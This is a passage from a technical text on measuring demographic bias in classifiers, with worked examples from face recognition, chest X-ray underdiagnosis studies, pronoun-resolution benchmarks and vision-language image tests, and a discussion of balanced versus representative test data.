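| 90% Polish | 38 | 66 | 1.7 |
| 95% Polish | 40 | 33 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the algorithm seems to favour Ghanaian men only because they are rarely compared with one another. Matched pairs are the better test for passports, since someone using a stolen passport would presumably choose one whose owner looks like them.

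For a search, the mix that matters is the database's. Grother gives an example with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, where false matches occur only within a group, at rates of 1 in 100,000 for the first and 1 in 10 million for the second. A search for someone from the first group produces 0.2 false matches on average, compared with 0.008 for the second. The ratio is 25, but it would be 100, the same as the ratio of the underlying rates, if the database held equal numbers from both groups. After 1,000 searches from each group, the first group would have 200 of the 208 false matches.

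### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and it also changes the gaps between groups. NIST explains that false match rates differ when one group's similarity scores are shifted relative to another's. In this invented example, scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Pairs of different people score 0 on average in group A and 0.5 in group B. Pairs of the same person average 7 in group A and 6.5 in group B.

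| | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million, A / B | 32 / 233 | 0.3 / 3.4 |
| Difference | 201 | 3.1 |
| Ratio, B to A | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| False non-match rate, A / B | 0.13% / 0.62% | 2.3% / 6.7% |
| Difference | 0.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Ratio, B to A | 4.6 | 2.9 |

With the higher threshold, the difference in false matches almost disappears, yet the ratio grows. For false non-matches, the difference grows and the ratio shrinks. A vendor could describe the same change as making the program fairer or less fair.

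To compare groups on false matches, NIST uses good portraits and sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003. To compare them on false non-matches, it compares airport photographs with portraits and sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00001. The two sets of figures therefore don't describe one system in use.

A favourable threshold can also make a gap seem to disappear. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, a think tank's defence of face recognition, notes that at one threshold in NIST's 2019 data, seven of the best algorithms had no difference in false match rates between white men, Black men, Asian men and white women. The comparison omits Black and Asian women. At the same threshold, several algorithms had rates of up to 0.003% for one of these two groups, compared with 0.001% for white men.

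## Reading chest X-rays: gaps before and after matching patients

A classifier that reads chest X-rays could help a hospital decide which patients a doctor should see first. If it labels a sick patient healthy, that patient may wait too long for treatment. In 2021 researchers reported that such mistakes were more common for women, Black patients and several other groups. Critics replied that differences in age and disease between the groups could produce the same result, and some retested similar classifiers on matched patients. Matching removed most of the gap between Black and white patients for one label but left most of it for another.

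### Sick patients labelled healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on each of three public collections and on all three combined. The collections are MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images from a Boston hospital), CheXpert (223,648 from Stanford) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH). Language software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports. An image counts as "no finding" if it has none of the listed diseases.

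"No finding" is the positive class here, which reverses the usual medical meaning of a positive result. The FPR, which the researchers call the underdiagnosis rate, is the share of images with disease that the classifier labels "no finding". The TPR is the share of disease-free images that it labels correctly, so a high TPR means few false alarms.

On MIMIC-CXR, the only collection for which the study had data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often even higher for people in two of these groups. For example, the classifier underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women. But on the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, and note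 that the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the classifier selectively labels these groups healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. They also calculated how often a "no finding" label was wrong, and this rate tended to be lower for women and younger patients, because fewer young patients are ill. As with COMPAS, the direction of the gap depended on whether the researchers grouped people by their true label or their predicted one.

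### Differences in age, disease and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not separate bias in the classifier from bias in the data. The groups differ in age and in how often they have each disease, and doctors may already have underdiagnosed some groups. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of white, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black patients had "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. They wrote that, with such differences, a single cut-off for everyone should be expected to produce unequal error rates. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a similar concern in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

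Faulty labels cause a different problem. In an invented example, each of two groups has 800 ill and 200 healthy patients. Radiologists diagnose everyone in group A correctly but miss 100 ill patients in group B, so the records list 300 people in group B as healthy. One classifier misclassifies 10% of truly ill and 10% of truly healthy patients in each group. Another has learned to copy the records and differs from them 10% of the time.

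| | Equally accurate classifier, A / B | Classifier that copies the records, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill patients labelled healthy | 10% / 10% | 10% / 20% |
| Measured underdiagnosis (FPR) | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Measured false alarms (1 − TPR) | 10% / 37% | 10% / 10% |

As Bernhardt and colleagues had warned, the biased classifier appears fair and the fair one appears biased. But the fair classifier appears to raise too many false alarms in group B, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found more missed disease and fewer false alarms in under-served groups. So underdiagnosis in the records, at least in this simple form, doesn't explain their result, and it could mean that the true gaps are larger than the ones they measured.

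The labels also contain ordinary errors. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists' annotations in which the software's "no finding" labels had an F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR) of only 0.76. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed at similar rates across most groups, and concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. However, similar disagreement rates don't rule out mistakes that radiologists share.

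According to Lee (2022) in *Diagnosis*, a news report on the exchange, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several points about disease prevalence, biased training data and automatic labels in their reply. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such classifiers. They had argued in their original paper that a classifier disadvantages a group when it misses that group's illnesses more often, even if this happens because the disease is rarer in that group.

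### Testing on matched patients

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the critics' explanation on white, Asian and Black patients in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The Black patients in the test sets were younger than the white patients, averaging 57 years against 64 in CheXpert and 61 against 66 in MIMIC-CXR. Black patients also more often had "no finding" (36% against 29% in MIMIC-CXR) and less often had pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs (17% against 27%).

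The preprint *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) gives the results below. The researchers drew new test sets from the original images so that the racial groups were equally large and similar in age and disease prevalence. They drew with replacement, so an image could appear several times. They set each classifier's cut-off to give an FPR of 20% across all patients. For pleural effusion, the positive class is the disease, so a low TPR means the classifier misses many patients who have it.

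| | AUC, white / Black | TPR, white / Black | FPR, white / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert, original | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| No finding, CheXpert, matched | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.19 / 0.25 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR, matched | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, original | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
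| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, matched | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, matched | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.16 |

On the original test sets, the classifiers tended to rate Black patients as healthier, assigning "no finding" more often and pleural effusion less often at a given true status. Matching eliminated the underdiagnosis gap for "no finding" on CheXpert and reduced it from 6 points to 1 on MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, the TPR gaps stayed at 6 and 5 points, and the FPR gaps shrank only a little. On CheXpert, matching also revealed an AUC gap of 0.02 against Black patients. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the classifiers really are worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients, although on MIMIC-CXR the AUC stayed slightly higher for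 Black patients.

Matching by race also changed the comparison between women and men, because sex was not one of the matched features. For "no finding" on CheXpert, TPR was 0.79 for both sexes before matching, but 0.78 for women and 0.82 for men afterwards. For pleural effusion, women's TPR went from 1 point below men's to 2 points above on CheXpert, and from 1 point below to 1 point above on MIMIC-CXR.

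The matched results look more precise than they are. CheXpert's test set has only 312 "no finding" images from Black patients, and matching only repeated some of them. The 95% confidence interval for these patients' true positive rate (TPR) still narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82 after matching. An interval that narrow would normally require several thousand different images.

### Why the false positive rate changed

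Because FPR does not depend on the base rate, matching the prevalence of "no finding" could not have closed the gap by itself. The resampling must also have changed which ill patients were in the test set.

Age is one likely reason. In an invented example, a classifier underdiagnoses 40% of ill patients under 50 and 15% of older ones, regardless of race. If 20% of ill white patients and 40% of ill Black patients are under 50, the underdiagnosis rate is 20% for white patients and 25% for Black patients. If the same share of each group were under 50, the gap would disappear.

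The mix of diseases may also contribute to the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and white patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that lung lesions were over-represented among underdiagnosed patients, while pleural effusion was under-represented. In the MIMIC-CXR test set that Glocker and colleagues used, pleural effusion appeared in 38% of white patients' images with disease and 26% of Black patients' images with disease. Black patients therefore had relatively more of the diseases that the classifier is more likely to miss.

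Glocker and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other hospital's images. Black patients' FPR for "no finding" stayed at 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR, whichever dataset the classifier was trained on. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the composition of the test sets causes the gaps, rather than bias in the models. This is weaker evidence than the matching experiment, because a classifier could have learned the same bias from either dataset. In both, for example, Black patients are younger and more often have "no finding".

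Whether to match patients by age depends on the question. Matched data can show whether a classifier treats Black and white patients differently when they are the same age and have the same diseases. A hospital that wants to know whom the classifier will harm needs the original mix, because its Black patients are younger than its white patients. The MIMIC-CXR test set contains 6,891 images of Black patients with disease. At white patients' FPR, the classifier would have labelled about 410 fewer of them "no finding". Even if age explains the whole racial gap, young patients of every race still face more underdiagnosis, and matching the races by age does not reduce that underdiagnosis.

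### Equal AUC with unequal error rates

AUC for "no finding" hardly differed between Black and white patients, even on the original test sets. On MIMIC-CXR it was 0.85 for both groups, so a study that reported only AUC would have missed the 6-point gap in underdiagnosis.

As with the toxicity scores, adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves its AUC unchanged but moves more images above a shared cut-off. Suppose scores for "no finding" follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, images with disease average 0 and disease-free images average 1.6. In group B, both averages are 0.2 higher. The cut-off is 0.84 for both groups.

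| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| FPR (disease labelled "no finding") | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| TPR (disease-free images labelled correctly) | 0.78 | 0.83 |

This is close to the original MIMIC-CXR result and is the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted as selective underdiagnosis. Glocker and colleagues describe such classifiers as performing differently across groups rather than worse for one of them, but acknowledge that the difference can have important clinical consequences. A sick patient in group B is more likely to be sent home, and the group's fewer false alarms do not help that patient.

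Raising the cut-off for group B by 0.2 would make both error rates equal across the two groups without retraining the classifier. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that hospitals would need to know each patient's group, that race has no clear boundaries, and that some combinations of groups have too few patients to set a cut-off reliably. If the groups' AUCs differ, equalising both error rates may also require deliberately making the classifier worse for one group.

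### Tests of newer models

Several newer studies find similar gaps. *meval* (2025), which introduces a statistical toolbox, found a significant racial gap in underdiagnosis on MIMIC-CXR. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text, and found that its underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

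In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the difference between AUC and error rates. They built 117 classifiers by combining nine publicly available image models with 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. Each classifier used one cut-off for all patients. The positive class is the finding, so a false positive means the classifier reported a finding the patient did not have.

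| Classifiers with a significant racial gap, out of 117 | AUC | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals combined | 40 | 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 | 107 |
| CheXpert only | 0 | 54 |

The 40 significant AUC gaps disappeared when the researchers analyzed each hospital separately. All the Hispanic patients in the combined test set came from MIMIC-CXR, and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so part of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals. The FPR gaps remained, with medians of 12 points in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert.

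When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view (whether the beam entered from the front or the back), these FPR gaps were still significant for 88 of the 117 classifiers. This result is more like the gap for pleural effusion, which remained after matching, than the gap for "no finding", which matching almost eliminated. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the classifiers detected a typical finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' images that showed it and 70% of white patients'. They raised false alarms on 13% and 28% of the images without the finding, respectively. However, the racial gaps in TPR were not statistically significant within either hospital, because far fewer images show a given finding than lack it.

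For insurance, by contrast, the FPR gap between groups was significant for 116 classifiers when the researchers compared patients within hospitals, but for only 18 when they also compared them within age bands. Most patients with Medicare, the public insurance for older people, are over 60, so much of the apparent effect of insurance was an effect of age.

The lack of significant AUC gaps does not prove that the classifiers rank images equally well for every race. In MIMIC-CXR, the median racial AUC gap was 0.06, but a gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. Lotfinia and colleagues were also stricter than most studies because they treated X-rays of the same patient as related evidence. When they randomly assigned race labels to patients, a test that counted every image separately produced "significant" FPR gaps 52% of the time, compared with 5% for their method.

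Some apparent disagreements between studies may be due to chance or the choice of metric. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men than women in three collections, including the Spanish collection PadChest. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUC gaps between the sexes only in PadChest, and these mostly favoured women. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports a racial gap of 8.7 points in AUPRC, which summarises precision over all cut-offs. But AUPRC rises with prevalence, and 18.3% of Black patients in that study had an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of white patients.

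Studies also disagree about whether the gaps arise because classifiers use information about a patient's age, sex or race. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their classifiers used race to detect disease, whereas *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that models' internal representations of such attributes lead to gaps. Balancing the training data by race is not enough to remove the gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained image models on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, the median FPR gap within hospitals was 0.096, compared with 0.089 for models trained on the original mix.

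Removing demographic information directly had more effect on the age gap. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took the representations that existing image models produce for CheXpert X-rays and erased whatever a linear classifier could use to identify age, sex and race. They then trained new disease classifiers on the edited representations. The gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank on the same test patients, so the make-up of the test set can't be the only cause of those gaps.

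## Pronouns and photographs: equal numbers, unequal examples

Matching the X-ray patients by age and disease changed the measured gaps because the groups' original cases differed in difficulty. The same problem affects tests of language and photographs, including some with equal numbers of women and men. Text about women may contain more names that a pronoun could refer to, and photographs of women may show different objects and places than photographs of men.

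### A pronoun and several names

*Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) presents 8,908 pairs of a pronoun and a name from Wikipedia. Each passage contains a pronoun such as "she" and two marked names, and a system has to decide which name, if either, the pronoun refers to. The researchers' search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so they selected passages to make the numbers equal. The bias score is the F1 score for feminine pronouns divided by the F1 score for masculine ones. A score below 1 means the system does worse on feminine pronouns.

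Four existing systems scored between 0.82 and 0.92. But a program that picked a name from the passage at random scored 0.90. When it could choose only between the two marked names, it scored 1.06. Webster and colleagues concluded that feminine pronouns had more names around them.

The ranking of the systems also depended on the test set. A rule-based system from 2013 had the lowest score on GAP (0.82) but scored 1.12 on OntoNotes, an older collection with mostly masculine pronouns. A neural system from 2017 had the highest score on GAP (0.92) but the lowest on OntoNotes (0.75).

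In *The Gap on GAP*, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) marked every personal name in GAP's 2,000 test passages. Passages with feminine pronouns contained 6.30 names on average, compared with 5.55 in those with masculine pronouns. The correct name was also further from feminine pronouns. Counting outwards from the pronoun, its average position was 2.32, compared with 1.86 for masculine pronouns.

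They also replaced F1 with accuracy, because F1 can penalise one wrong answer more than another that is just as wrong. In the passage "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison", "her" refers to Kathleen, and the marked names are Kathleen and Theresa. Under F1, a system that answers "Theresa" makes two errors, missing Kathleen and wrongly choosing Theresa, but one that answers "Myra" is penalised only for missing Kathleen, because Myra is not a marked name.

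The table gives the accuracy on feminine pronouns divided by the accuracy on masculine ones for four simple rules that ignore gender.

| Rule | Every passage counts equally | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a random name | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Pick the nearest name | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pick the second nearest | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Pick the third nearest | 1.35 | 1.01 |

With equal weights, picking the nearest name looks heavily biased against women and picking the third nearest looks heavily biased against men.

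### Reweighting the passages

Kocijan and colleagues calculated the weights in four steps.

1. List the properties that should not differ between the genders. Here these are the number of names in the passage and the position of the correct name.
2. For each value of each property, such as "five names" or "second nearest", require the feminine and masculine passages with that value to have the same total weight.
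3. Require both genders to have the same total weight overall, and allow no negative weights.
4. Of all the weights that meet these requirements, choose the most even ones. The method takes every pair of passages of the same gender, adds up the larger weight in each pair, and makes that sum as small as possible. This limits how far the weights can disturb properties that are not on the list.

In this invented example, a system's accuracy depends only on whether the name nearest the pronoun is the correct one. The system solves 80% of the passages where it is and 50% of the others, regardless of gender.

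| | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest name correct | 60 passages, weight 0.83 each | 40 passages, weight 1.25 each |
| Another name correct | 40 passages, weight 1.25 each | 60 passages, weight 0.83 each |
| Accuracy, equal weights | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy, reweighted | 65% | 65% |

The weights make each of the four kinds of passage count as 50 passages, which raises the bias score from 0.91 to 1. If the system solved only 70% and 40% of the two kinds of feminine passage, the score would rise from 0.76 to 0.85. The weights would then remove only the part of the gap that comes from harder passages.

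The four simple rules score about 1 after reweighting because the method equalises the properties they depend on. This confirms that the calculation works, but the passages may still differ in difficulty for other reasons. For example, Webster and colleagues noticed that many feminine pronouns in Wikipedia refer to characters in films and television. The method also balances each property separately, so the passages can still differ in how often properties occur together, such as many names and a correct name far from the pronoun.

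Balancing both properties by removing passages would have left less than 70% of the test set. Reweighting avoids this loss, but it gives some passages much more weight than others. The ten largest weights average 6.3, compared with an average of 1 across all passages, because few masculine passages have very many names or a correct name very far from the pronoun. Kocijan and colleagues therefore recommend a version that leaves out the most extreme passages and keeps 1,670 of the 2,000.

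They tested 16 trained systems, including these six:

| System | Equal weights | Reweighted | Reweighted and trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT trained on WikiCREM, another set of Wikipedia passages | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BERT trained on GAP | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Referential Reader | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| E2E | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| E2E with adversarial training | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

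No system's score changed by more than 0.03 with the full set of weights, and none crossed 1. The ranking by closeness to 1 did change. Referential Reader rose from joint tenth to joint fourth. The two E2E systems swapped places with the full weights and swapped back with the trimmed ones, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. BERT's improvement after training on GAP was significant on the trimmed set.

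So the two imbalances explain a large bias in the simple rules but very little of the bias in trained systems, whose accuracy depends less on the number and position of names. BERT does worse on feminine pronouns even when the feminine and masculine examples match in these properties.

### Rewording the same sentences

Researchers can avoid unequal passages by writing templates and using each with both "he" and "she", as with the toxicity templates. The result then depends on which templates they write. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) made small changes to two such tests that should not affect social bias.

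The first test, Winogender, measures how often a model links "he" and "she" to different people in otherwise identical sentences. In one example, an engineer tells a client "that he would need to make all future payments on time". Selvam and colleagues replaced words in the sentences with near-synonyms, or added adjectives or irrelevant clauses such as "who just returned from the beach".

| Sentence pairs with different answers for "he" and "she" | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
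|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5% | 5.5% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 10.1% |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% | 9.8% |
| Near-synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

On Winogender's original sentences, UnifiedQA large looks slightly less biased than UnifiedQA base. This is weak evidence, because their scores of 15.4% and 16.7% correspond to 37 and 40 of the 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences. With a clause added after the occupation, the large model looks much more biased. Selvam and colleagues write that adding an adjective after the occupation makes the large model look 10% less biased, but their table shows a 10-point increase in measured bias.

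In the second test, BiasNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man bought a bagel", so the model should answer "neutral". The score is the share of neutral answers, so a higher score counts as less bias.

| Neutral answers | ALBERT | ELMo-DA | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
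| Original sentences | 44.8% | 41.6% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 51.3% |
| Added clause | 60.9% | 40.4% | 30.3% | 15.7% | 60.8% |
| Negated verb | 45.8% | 13.4% | 20.0% | 10.5% | 62.6% |

Changing "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences lowers ELMo-DA's score from well above RoBERTa-base's to below it. By Selvam and colleagues' own definition, fewer neutral answers mean more bias, yet they describe this drop as a reduction in ELMo-DA's bias. The drop may have nothing to do with gender, because the score does not compare sentences about men with sentences about women, and a model that simply handles negation badly also loses points.

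Selvam and colleagues also rebuilt BiasNLI 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its 164 occupations. The scores of ALBERT, ELMo-DA and DistilRoBERTa overlapped so much that their ranking could depend on which occupations were sampled. Scores varied less with larger samples.

Recent models are also sensitive to such choices. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models, which score the answers of other models during training, on Winogender. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of their decisions. One model's slight preference for the female version became a clear preference for the male one. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that the measured bias of 13 language models varied with the context around a stereotype.

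Differences in content can also make two tests disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both tests check whether a language model finds a stereotypical sentence more probable than a version with the gender changed. They are not classifier tests, because they have no true labels to predict. The researchers corrected or removed faulty items and sorted the remaining 410 into four types of stereotype. Roles and behaviours made up 53.5% of the items in CrowS-Pairs but 22.0% in StereoSet. Across about 20 models and debiased variants, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.33 for the original items and 0.45 for the corrected ones. It rose to 0.67 when each type counted equally. Closer agreement does not prove that either test predicts harm in use. All the models were also older ones related to BERT.

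### What surrounds people in photographs

Photographs differ in even more ways than sentences do. For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) covered the people in everyday COCO photographs with a rectangle. A classifier could still tell photographs of women from those of men with an AUC of 0.71. Using only the average colour of the picture, it reached an AUC of 0.58, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women appeared close up.

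Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, asked how much such differences affect bias tests of vision-language models, which process both images and text. They used four sets of photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They first took equal numbers of photographs of women and men from each set and trained classifiers to guess gender from one feature at a time.

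| Information available | Accuracy in guessing gender |
|---|---|
| Objects in the photograph | 71–81% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58–66% |
| Colour | 56–68% |
| Lighting | 50–60% |

Guessing at random would give 50%. Lighting was close to that on every set except PHASE.

They then measured bias in two kinds of model. Generative models, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to questions about a person's character, skills or suitability for a job. The metric, YGap, is the share of "Yes" answers for men minus the share for women. A photograph cannot show whether someone is selfish, so there is no true label and YGap amounts to a selection-rate gap. Each model gets one signed figure for all the questions, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out.

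CLIP models score how well a caption fits an image. For a caption such as "A photo of a doctor", the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring photographs from a set with equally many women and men. MaxSkew is calculated by dividing the more common gender's share of those photographs by one half, its share of the full set, and taking the natural logarithm of the result. If 600 of the 1,000 show men, MaxSkew is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18.

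Hirota and colleagues changed one feature at a time and measured bias again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or altered the brightness. These are the largest effects of the weakest masking and blurring:

| Change to the photographs | Model and test set | Bias score, before → after | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of objects masked | InternVL-2.5, MIAP | +0.83 → +0.42 points | 49% |
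| Background weakly blurred | mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 → −2.53 points | 175% |
| 10% of objects masked | CLIP ViT-B/32, FACET | 0.160 → 0.127 | 22% |
| Background weakly blurred | CLIP ViT-B/32, PHASE | 0.180 → 0.250 | 43% |

The paper's headline figures, 175% for generative models and 43% for CLIP models, both come from blurring. The 175% is a change of 1.6 percentage points in a gap that was small to begin with. The change in MaxSkew on PHASE corresponds to the more common gender's share rising from about 60% to 64%. (The printed scores differ by 38%, not 43%, perhaps because the researchers averaged the changes over several samples.)

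Masking objects also changed the order of the models. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the five models compared with no masking, but the second largest when 20% or 30% of the objects were masked. Its unmasked gap of 0.65 points was barely smaller than the next two, at 0.68 and 0.72.

### Gender or general damage

Blurring and masking may also make the models worse at interpreting photographs in general. Suppose a model answers "Yes" for 40% of men and 44% of women. If blurring changes half of those answers to "Unsure" for both genders, YGap shrinks from −4 to −2 points, a 50% change with no cause specific to gender.

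Hirota and colleagues checked whether their changes hid a person's gender from human viewers. People shown 200 of the most strongly altered photographs still identified the labelled gender at least 99.5% of the time. The researchers also altered brightness as a comparison, since lighting is mostly unrelated to gender. This usually changed YGap by less than 10% and MaxSkew by less than 2%, which they took as support for their view that a feature distorts a bias score when it is correlated with gender.

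Brightness is a weak comparison, however, because it disturbs these models less than blurring does, even on tasks that have nothing to do with gender. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured how image changes affect accuracy on general questions. Across nine models, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass" blur lowered it by 8.1 points. That blur covered the whole picture and distorted it differently from the background blur, so the figure does not apply directly to background blurring. Most mild changes in the same study lowered accuracy by a point or less, and *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage.

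Masking can also mislead models. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out small parts of a picture made convolutional networks, an older type of image model, predict wrong classes based on the pattern of black patches. Vision transformers, the type used in the CLIP models here, were affected much less in an example from that study, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces.

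Blurring the background raised MaxSkew for nearly every CLIP model and test set. If blurring only made the photographs harder to tell apart, the models should have chosen more randomly and MaxSkew should have fallen towards zero. Earlier work summarised in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that damaged images do look more alike to CLIP models. The person probably has more influence on the choice when the background is blurred, so the original photographs may have hidden some of the models' response to gender. Masking objects almost always lowered MaxSkew, which could reflect either general damage to the images or the loss of objects associated with one gender.

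The results for the generative models do not separate general damage from an effect of gendered backgrounds. Hirota and colleagues do not report how often each model output "Yes" for each gender, or whether its accuracy on unrelated questions fell. Either figure would help to distinguish the two.

If a model's output depends on the rooms people are in, and women and men appear in different rooms, the model will treat them differently in use, so the influence of backgrounds is not always a measurement error. Hirota and colleagues kept the whole photograph, which an earlier study had cropped to the person, because models in use receive complete scenes.

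They consider it infeasible to build a test set without such differences, because nobody can label every feature of a photograph and image generators that could produce matched pictures have biases of their own. They advise choosing photographs more carefully and reporting each bias score with its average percentage change when the photographs are altered. In their example, a YGap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is better evidence of low bias than a YGap of 0.03 that changes by 50%.

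They also suggest combining the two figures as bias × (1 + α × change), where α sets how much stability matters. With α = 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the unstable one still looks better. The formula matches their own judgement only if α is above 2. Percentage changes, like ratios of small error rates, look large when the original gap is close to zero. Reporting the change in percentage points would avoid this.

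## Balanced, representative or reweighted test data

Researchers disagree about whom a bias test should include. Some prefer balanced test sets, some want data that match the people a classifier will be used on, and others report ordinary results next to results that control for known differences between groups. The choice matters most for metrics that depend on base rates, such as precision, accuracy and selection rate.

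### The case for balanced data

Orgad and Belinkov argue that bias metrics depend on the make-up of the whole test set, so researchers measuring a model's bias should use data that are as unbiased as possible. On the biographies, the classifier labelled women as nurses too readily, but precision revealed this only on the balanced test sets. Orgad and Belinkov treat balancing as one way to "normalise" a test set, and for other tasks they suggest removing names or harmful words.

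They also advise holding either the metric or the dataset fixed while varying the other, so that studies can be compared. If each study uses its own metric and its own mix of people, nobody can tell whether a new debiasing method is better than an old one.

However, oversampling and subsampling gave very different sufficiency figures in Orgad and Belinkov's experiment, so researchers who agree to balance the groups still have to agree on how common each class should be. Balanced groups can also differ in how difficult their examples are, which is why the GAP passages needed weights.

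### The case for representative data

A representative test set shows how many people a classifier will harm and who they are. In the screening example, the employer rejects 9 of 30 qualified women and 24 of 120 qualified men, so men make up most of the people wrongly rejected. With a balanced test set of 30 qualified applicants of each sex, the figures would be 9 women and 6 men. An employer planning an appeals process needs the counts from the representative set. A qualified woman may care more about her own risk of rejection, which is 30% on either test set.

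Precision is also easiest to interpret on representative data, because it then describes the people who actually apply.

But a test set that represents one hospital or county may not represent another. A representative test set will also contain few members of small groups, so the results for those groups will be noisy. Even with plenty of representative data, a gap between groups does not show that the developers could have built a better model.

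### Why the best possible predictor can have gaps

Pfohl and colleagues start from this last problem. They ask when predictors that give the true probability of an outcome, given the available information, would perform equally well for every group.

Suppose that in both group A and group B, 95% of people with steady incomes repay a loan, compared with 60% of people with irregular incomes. If a classifier can use only whether a person's income is steady, the most accurate prediction is that everyone will repay. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B have steady incomes, this prediction is right for 88% of group A and 74% of group B. No other classifier using the same information could do better for either group.

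Pfohl and colleagues describe several ways groups can differ. The examples in the table below are invented, and the last two columns show what an evaluator has to hold equal for the performance gap to disappear.

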